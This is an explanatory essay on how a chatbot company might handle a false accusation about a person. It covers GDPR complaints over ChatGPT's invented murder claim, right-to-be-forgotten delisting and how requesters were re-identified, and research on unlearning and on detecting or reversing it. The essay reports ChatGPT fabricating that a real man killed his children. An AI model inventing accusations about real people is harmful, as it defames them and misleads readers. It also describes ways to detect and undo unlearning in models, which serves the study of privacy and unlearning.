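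noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that in an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI argued that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb accepts that blocking may limit the damage, but argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as well as to data it shows people.

That argument is easy to follow for a database, where a wrong date of birth stays in its field whether or not anyone displays it. A language model that made up the murders may contain no equivalent record, so the system may hold nothing false about Holmen until somebody asks. In that case, a block that always worked would leave no inaccurate statement to correct. The true details in the answer suggest the model had learned something about Holmen, unless they were lucky guesses, but they don't show that it had stored the false claim about the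 murders.

It is also unclear whether an invented statement counts as personal data. In an October 2026 analysis, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT's answer gave ages, a date and a prison sentence, so by that test it would probably count once ChatGPT had produced it. Even then, the law requires reasonable steps, and a regulator could decide that a block was the best step available.

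No regulator has yet decided. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over Holmen's complaint in 2025, and noyb still lists it as pending a year and eight months after filing. The date-of-birth complaint also went to Ireland. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but over other matters, such as its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled that fine in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

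ChatGPT had meanwhile stopped repeating the claim because OpenAI had given it web search, rather than because of a block. On the day it filed the complaint, noyb reported that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* includes OpenAI's reply that the case concerned an earlier version. A search for his name that day would have found little about murder, but later searches would have found the complaint and the news reports about it.

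Holmen feared that someone would read the answer and believe it, since some people think "there is no smoke without fire". As far as the complaint shows, he was the only person who had read it. noyb published the complaint with his address blacked out but his name and ChatGPT's entire answer left in. Fortune (2025) declined to print the answer in full but still summarised the accusation. Holmen may have judged the publicity worthwhile, because it put pressure on OpenAI and made clear that the story was false, but it wasn't necessary for the legal argument. noyb didn't identify the public figure in its earlier complaint, although Christakis notes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that people presumed it was noyb's founder, Max Schrems.

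### Why Google shows the notice to almost everyone

In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property. The ruling established a "right to be forgotten", under which search engines must, on request, remove links to inadequate, irrelevant or outdated pages from the results for a person's name. The pages stay online, and other searches can still find them.

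Google had planned to tell users when it had removed search results, as it does for pirated material. European regulators objected that a notice shown only on affected searches would reveal who had wanted information suppressed, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice*. So Google put a line at the bottom of most searches for a name: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe." The line appears whether or not Google has removed anything, according to its *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice*.

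If Vell had a link removed, a parent searching for her would see the same notice as a parent searching for any other teacher. Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A* complained that the notice had lost its purpose because it no longer told users which results Google had altered. It predicted that people would ignore the notice, which would be ideal for Vell.

At first, Google's list of names was incomplete, and searches for celebrities were supposed to show no notice, apparently because people would guess that the celebrity had asked for a removal. That leaves a problem with people who are only somewhat famous. Searches for Max Mosley, who had won court cases over pictures of himself, did show the notice, and users could easily have inferred that he had asked for a removal.

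*Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in September 2026. The designation comes from a different law than Holmen's complaint and doesn't settle it, but it makes the comparison with Google harder to avoid. The main practical difference is that Google adds its notice below a normal page of results, while ChatGPT's filter replaced the whole answer, which wouldn't be feasible for every name.

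### Finding the people behind the removals

A uniform notice hides who asked for a removal only if users can't work it out from the search results. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) showed that they often could. Google used to tell websites which of their pages it had delisted, without saying who had asked. The BBC and three British newspapers republished those links, 283 in all, and the researchers tried to identify the people who had made the requests.

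Suppose one of the articles reports a fraud trial and names the defendant and a witness called Vell. Searching for the headline and the defendant's name finds the article, but searching for the headline and Vell's name doesn't, so Vell must have made the request. The articles named about two people on average, so this took few searches. The method identified 80 people, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles. The researchers think most of the other articles didn't name the person who made the request.

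The researchers then looked for delisted articles that nobody had republished. Starting from about 85,000 pages on the site of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, they narrowed the search to 4,164 articles, found two that had been delisted, and identified the people who had requested the delistings. They told Google and did not make the names public.

Google could defeat the El Mundo method by hiding an article from every search, but that would also hide it from people looking for the defendant. Somebody who knew that the article existed might still notice that it never appeared. An easier route was to use Google's notices telling publishers which pages it had delisted, which the El Mundo method did not need. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google has since stopped identifying the pages to publishers, following a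 Swedish decision that took effect in December 2023.

A chatbot's name filter is much easier to detect. A parent can ask about Vell and then about another teacher at the school, and see that only the question about Vell produces an error.

### How often hiding something draws attention to it

Xue and colleagues also checked whether republishing the links had caused a Streisand effect. For each of the 80 people, they compared how often the person's name appeared in Google searches and Twitter posts in the two months before republication and the two months after. Google had no usable figures for 58 of the people, which suggests that few users searched for them in either period.

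| | People with data | Attention rose | Attention fell | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 22 | 10 | 12 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Twitter posts | 44 | 20 | 24 | 9.3 times | 2.3 times |

Attention fell slightly more often than it rose, so most people who asked for a removal didn't suffer a Streisand effect. On Twitter, the average rise was larger than the average fall, but the average rise is based on only ten people, and one person's 31-fold rise accounts for about a third of it. It leaves out ten others whom nobody had mentioned beforehand, because any relative increase from zero is infinite. The researchers say the spikes could be random noise. They also point out that the news sites published the links without saying who had asked for the removals, and that naming people might have had a much stronger effect.

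The best-documented case of censorship increasing access to information involves a service rather than a person. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts used data on individual social media users before and after China blocked Instagram in September 2014. According to their abstract for a talk at the University of Washington, the block led millions of people to acquire virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around the censorship, and to join Twitter and Facebook. These people had not been political, but they began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists. Lantern says in a summary of the paper that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day.

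That change happened so quickly that the block is the obvious cause, although other events can have a similar effect. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that the pandemic also led more people to evade the censors.

Hobbs and Roberts attribute the result to habit. Instagram's users wanted their photographs back, and the tool that restored them also gave users access to other blocked sites. Almost nobody has a habit of reading about Vell, so blocking her name wouldn't provoke that reaction. It could still happen on a smaller scale if a parent who hit the block tried another company's chatbot, and that chatbot had found a news report about the accusation.

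Cases like Instagram's are also the ones researchers can see. The Open Technology Fund describes the block as an exception to a firewall that usually works. When suppression succeeds, there is no spike in downloads or famous lawsuit, so the well-known examples make it look as if suppression usually fails. By May 2016 Google had removed roughly 650,000 links under the right to be forgotten, but few people could name anyone who had asked except Costeja, whose court case made him famous. The list of names that stopped ChatGPT has the same bias. It includes only the six that users found, and there may have been others that nobody typed.

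Xue and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from a list of delisted articles instead of a list of scandals. Their sample still includes only links that news sites chose to republish and people named in the articles. If anything, those people were more exposed than the average person who asks for a removal.

### A refusal that reveals nothing about Vell

A refusal reveals nothing about whether Vell complained if the chatbot would have been equally likely to refuse had she not complained. In symbols, with C for "this person complained" and R for "the chatbot refused":

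$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

A chatbot's response reveals nothing about who complained only if the response is equally likely for people who complained and people who didn't. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people have complained to the company, and that its filter blocks all of them and 10 others by mistake. A parent who finds a name blocked can be 91% sure that the person complained. If the company also blocked 900 random names to hide the complaints, the probability would drop to about 10%, which is still a hundred times the ordinary rate, and the chatbot would stop working for 900 people through no fault of their own. If the chatbot treats everybody alike, the probability stays at 0.1%.

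The company therefore needs a rule it can afford to apply to everyone, which means a rule about accusations rather than names.

| What the company does | What a new parent sees | What she can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks Vell's name | An error | Something is unusual about Vell |
| Refuses to discuss people who complained | "For privacy reasons, I can't discuss Nora Vell" | Vell probably asked for this |
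| Refuses to discuss any private person's criminal record | The same refusal for any teacher, but only if she asks about crime | Nothing about Vell |
| Leaves out every accusation against a private person that it can't trace to a reliable source | "Nora Vell teaches maths" | Nothing about Vell |

The wording of a refusal matters less than which names trigger it. Even a harmless-sounding phrase like "for privacy reasons" singles Vell out if the model doesn't use it for other teachers. ChatGPT later replied that several people share the name David Mayer, an explanation that works for a common name but would look odd for a rare one.

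Even a well-worded refusal could expose Vell in other ways. If the rule started the day after she complained, anyone who had asked the week before could compare the answers. If the website refused and the API didn't, a developer could find out what the website was hiding. An answer that appears and then vanishes, as ChatGPT's did, shows that something was deleted. To prevent that, the company would have to check the text before displaying any of it.

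Refusing to discuss criminal records wouldn't have helped Holmen by itself, because he only asked the chatbot who he was. Checking for unsupported accusations and leaving them out would have helped, if the check had caught this one. It would also let the chatbot report a real conviction with a source, which a blanket refusal wouldn't. But the check could fail, since Google's AI Overviews allegedly cited pages that didn't support their accusations. The company would also have to decide who counts as a private person, the same difficulty Google has with celebrities. And noyb wouldn't be satisfied if the model still contained false data about someone.

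None of this helps the parent who has already read that Vell committed fraud. The company would still have to write to her.

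## Tests of models made to forget a person

The company's remaining option is to change the model so that it stops making the claim about Nora Vell. A parent then sees no denial, and gets no error message when she types the name. But the change can leave an unlearning trace, a detectable difference in the model's behaviour that shows someone removed something. If the trace points to Vell, it raises the same suspicion as a blocked name, and if it also points to fraud, it reveals the accusation.

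### A model that never saw the data

Unlearning succeeds completely if nobody can tell the altered model from one trained without the data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, gave an early formal version of this standard for networks that recognise images. The standard requires removing only what the deleted data added. A model that never saw Vell's name can still predict that a maths teacher has a degree, so the altered model may do so too.

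They measure the gap between the two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single question to a chatbot, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

where a runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability that the altered model gives answer a, and Q(a) is the probability for a model trained without the data. The sum is zero only if the two models give every answer equally often. Golatkar and colleagues set a stricter standard, which covers anything an observer could calculate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

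A company could meet the standard by deleting the data and training the model again from scratch. For a large language model, that often takes weeks and costs millions of dollars, according to *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025), so no company will retrain its model each time a teacher complains. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and averaging their answers. Deleting data then means retraining only the one model that used it, but the developer has to plan for this before the first training run.

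### Two cheaper methods

Most methods instead give the finished model a little more training. Training normally reduces a model's loss, which for an answer a to a question q is

$$\ell(q,a) = -\ln p(a \mid q)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. One method raises the loss on the unwanted answer, which makes that answer less likely. Another trains the model to give a neutral reply, such as "I don't know". The company minimises one of these two quantities:

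$$L_{\text{raise}} = -\,\ell(q,a) + \lambda R \qquad\qquad L_{\text{refuse}} = \ell(q,a_0) + \lambda R$$

Here, a is the unwanted answer and a₀ is the neutral reply. R is the average loss on data the company wants the model to retain, and λ sets the weight of R.

The formula for raising the loss has no stopping point. If "fraud" has a probability of 85%, its loss is 0.16. At 2%, which might be normal for a stranger's name, the loss is 3.9. The company should stop there, but the first term keeps rewarding lower probabilities, and at 0.001% the loss is 11.5. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows, using an approximation, that raising the loss reproduces the retrained model only under a restrictive condition. Otherwise, it can leave the model further from the retrained one than it was before.

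### A forgotten name, an unknown name and an ordinary name

Suppose someone asks a model which crime, if any, a person has committed. The table gives invented probabilities, in per cent, for three people. The training data contain a lot about Paul Orme, an ordinary teacher, and nothing about Ida Tansley. Assume for now that the only training documents that mention Vell are a few that accuse her of fraud. A model that had perfectly forgotten her would then treat her exactly like Tansley.

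| Name | None | Fraud | Theft | "I don't know" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orme (ordinary) | 80 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Tansley (unknown) | 30 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| Vell, before unlearning | 5 | 85 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Vell, after raising the loss on "fraud" | 31 | 0.001 | 2 | 61 | 6 |
| Vell, after refusal training | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 99 | 0.15 |

Refusal training makes Vell's name stand out. If a parent asks ten times, the model has a 90% chance of answering "I don't know" every time about Vell, but only a 0.6% chance about Tansley. The refusals don't reveal the accusation, though, because "fraud" and "theft" are both now 40 times less likely as answers about Vell than about Tansley.

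Raising the loss has the opposite result. Vell's row looks almost normal, and a parent would need about 150 answers before the absence of "fraud" became statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But someone who can read the probabilities will see that "fraud" is 2,000 times less likely for Vell than for Tansley, while "theft" is unchanged, and can infer the accusation from that.

The divergence from Tansley's row is 0.46 after refusal training and only 0.02 after raising the loss. A company that checked its work with this average would therefore prefer raising the loss, even though that method singles out fraud. In practice, raising the loss can also damage the model's answers more widely, and anyone would notice a chatbot that produced nonsense only about Vell.

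Unlearning researchers call this a Streisand effect because trying to remove an item makes it more noticeable to someone examining the model, even without any publicity. The sign may be an evasive or nonsensical answer, or unusual confidence. *LoTUS* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a forgotten picture of a cat as an aeroplane.

Some tests of unlearning reward this kind of overshooting. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, rank the true answer about a person against other candidates and convert its rank into a score:

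$$\text{Exposure} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of candidates} - \text{rank}}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

These tests treat a low score as a sign of good unlearning, and the score is lowest when the model ranks the true answer last. But a model that had never seen the person would have no reason to rank the true answer last. With 21 equally plausible candidates, it would rank the true answer 11th on average, for a score of 50. Scores near zero for one person after another would suggest that someone had pushed the true answers down the ranking.

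### Early tests with faces and deleted records

Golatkar and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to make the networks forget a hundred pictures of one celebrity. A network retrained without those pictures got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had seen other pictures of the same person. Deleting the celebrity's name from the possible outputs, which is close to what an output filter does, made the network get all of them wrong. Since a network that had never seen the pictures would still recognise most of them, failing on every one would be a sign that something had been removed.

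Golatkar and colleagues also tried retraining the network with random names on the forgotten pictures. Its confidence on those pictures then clustered around the level of guessing, unlike that of a network that had never seen them. They concluded that this method could reveal more about which pictures were removed than the original network did. Their own method, which adds noise to the weights, came closer to the confidence of a network that had never seen the pictures, but it raised the error rate on new pictures from 10.2% to about 14%.

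Even full retraining can reveal that a record was deleted if an observer has the model's answers from before and after the deletion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on classifiers, including decision trees, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. The observer had to distinguish records that the developer had deleted from records the model had never used. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an observer of one well-built decision tree scored close to 0.5 using only the original model and 0.89 by comparing the two versions, so the deletion exposed records that the original model had protected.

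In most of these tests the two versions differed by a single record. A chatbot company usually changes many things at once, so a parent who had saved an old answer about Vell would probably see changes in the answers about other teachers too. The attack still worked when the developer deleted a group of records or added new ones at the same time. It failed when the classifier gave only its top answer without probabilities, which is closer to what a chatbot's users see. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes a similar risk for language models. Retraining a model without someone's data can still expose that data if an observer can get the probabilities from both versions.

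### Whether something about a name is missing

Detecting that a company has used unlearning at all is the easiest task. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish language models that had undergone unlearning from the originals. It was right more than 90% of the time, even on questions unrelated to the removed material, but this depended on what it could examine. The models' internal activity revealed more than the text of their answers. For one of the two unlearning methods, the text of answers to unrelated questions gave 96% accuracy with a large model but 54%, barely better than chance, with a small one.

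The models in those tests had hazardous knowledge about subjects such as biology and hacking removed, a far larger change than removing one claim about a teacher. The classifier also had to be trained on answers from both the original and altered models. If a company handles thousands of deletion requests, a parent who learns that it has removed something from a model can't infer anything about Vell.

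The closest test of whether someone can identify a forgotten person used invented actors. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, taught two small Llama models 20 biographical facts about each actor and then applied one of five unlearning methods. Competing teams had to sort the actors into those the model should still remember, those it should have forgotten and those it had never seen. Some teams examined the models' internal activity as well as their answers.

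The best team scored 0.18 for identifying forgotten actors, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. For individual facts, the best score was 0.15. Forgotten actors made up 16% of the dataset. If they made up the same share of the test, a team that randomly labelled 16% of the actors as forgotten would have scored about 0.16.

These results look good for Vell, but the teams did little better with the actors that the models should have remembered. The winning team scored 0.67 on them, where random labels would have scored 0.64 and labelling every actor "remembered" would have scored 0.78. The organisers concluded that retained knowledge is comparatively easy to identify, but these figures barely support that. The models may have had little to forget because they hadn't learned the biographies well.

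Kwon and colleagues found the same problem in two other tests, which used invented people and models that process both images and text. After training, the models often couldn't give the names and jobs that researchers would then try to remove. Such a test can make unlearning look successful and undetectable when it has done nothing.

The competition slightly supports the example with Tansley. Teams were a little better at spotting forgotten actors when a model had undergone refusal training, and the organisers suggest this was because the model tended to answer "I don't know". However, the differences between methods were small, and the results overlapped.

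### Whether it was this accusation

A parent who suspects that the company removed something about Vell still has to guess what it was, which could be her address. *FUMA*, by Mou, Deepak and colleagues (2025), tested this second step with 200 fictional authors and 200 real public figures. The researchers made copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each of which had unlearned the answer to one question, mostly by raising the loss on that answer. An observer who knew that the researchers had removed the answer to exactly one of five questions then had to pick that question. In the harder version, all five questions were about the same person.

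| What the observer could use | Correct, five questions about anyone | Correct, five questions about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% | 20% |
| The text of the model's answers, which GPT-4 examined | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The model's loss, in the best version of the test | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| The model's weights, with a simple test | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| The model's weights, with the best test | 99% | 99% |

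Researchers have shown that an observer can identify which fact about a person was removed from a model, but only with access to the model's weights. Companies keep the weights of most leading chatbots secret. The text of the model's answers was almost useless to GPT-4 when it had one guess. With two guesses about a single person, GPT-4 found the right question 52% of the time, against 40% by chance, so the text may contain a weak signal.

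The 99% also depends on the unlearning method. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights attached to the original model, and the best test compared these with the original weights. If a company retrained all the weights instead, the observer might have to rely on something closer to the simple test. Mou and colleagues expect their findings to hold in that case but haven't tested it.

An observer who had the model's weights could find the right question even in a long list. The best test picked it out of 1,000 candidates 98% of the time. In 30 models that had unlearned something about a real public figure, the test found the question among 2,878 candidates 90% of the time, starting from only a list of topics. The trace was also stronger when the researchers removed more facts about the same person. A company that tried to be thorough by removing ten versions of the fraud claim could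 therefore make the removal easier to detect.

Observers with less access can do better than guessing if they have the model from before unlearning. In the easier version of the test, comparing the loss before and after unlearning identified the right question 49% of the time. But anyone with the earlier model could ask it about Vell.

False statements can leave traces too. For *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), researchers trained a language model on 100 pieces of text with personal data, 100 with incorrect information and 100 random strings, then tried to remove each set. After ten rounds of unlearning, an observer could still distinguish the removed personal data from text not used in its training with nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports that detection worked at every stage of unlearning. However, the observer already had the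 text. Someone who suspects that a model once contained the sentence "Vell committed fraud" might confirm it this way, but a parent with no suspicion wouldn't know what to test.

None of these experiments tested what ordinary users notice after an accusation is removed, and their observers were looking for a trace. On this evidence, Vell has little to fear from parents reading a chatbot's answers, unless the answers about her become visibly odd. A determined investigator is a greater risk to her if the company publishes its model's weights.

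### When no document makes the accusation

The example with Tansley assumed that some training documents accused Vell. If the chatbot made the accusation up, there are no such documents to remove, so a retrained model would learn from the same data and could invent the claim again. Researchers still promote unlearning as a remedy for mistakes, and *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists incorrect outputs among the problems it is meant to reduce.

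Removing what the model has learned about Vell would probably make such guesses more likely. In the invented figures, changing Vell from an ordinary name to an unknown one would raise the probability of "fraud" from 1% to 2%.

The company could instead apply either formula to the false answer itself, because the formulas need only a question and an answer, not a document. This might well stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, but it would suppress the answer without removing what produced it. The model could generate a theft accusation against Vell next time. It could also repeat the fraud claim in another language, since Savelli and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning in one language doesn't always carry over to others. Later updates could also bring the claim back, since *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that a small amount of further training can easily restore behaviour a model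 appeared to have lost.

The company would also have trouble knowing when to stop. If the claim came from a real document, the company could in principle retrain a model without that document and see how likely "fraud" should be. An invented claim has no document to leave out, so the best available guide is how the model answers about other obscure teachers. The experiments described here don't show how well that guide would work, because in all of them the researchers removed something the model had learned, or was supposed to have learned, from its training data.

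The same training would be better used to teach the model to say "I don't know" when asked whether someone committed a crime, if it has no reliable information about that person. That would address the guessing that produced the claim. It also wouldn't single Vell out, because the model's answers about Tansley would change in the same way.
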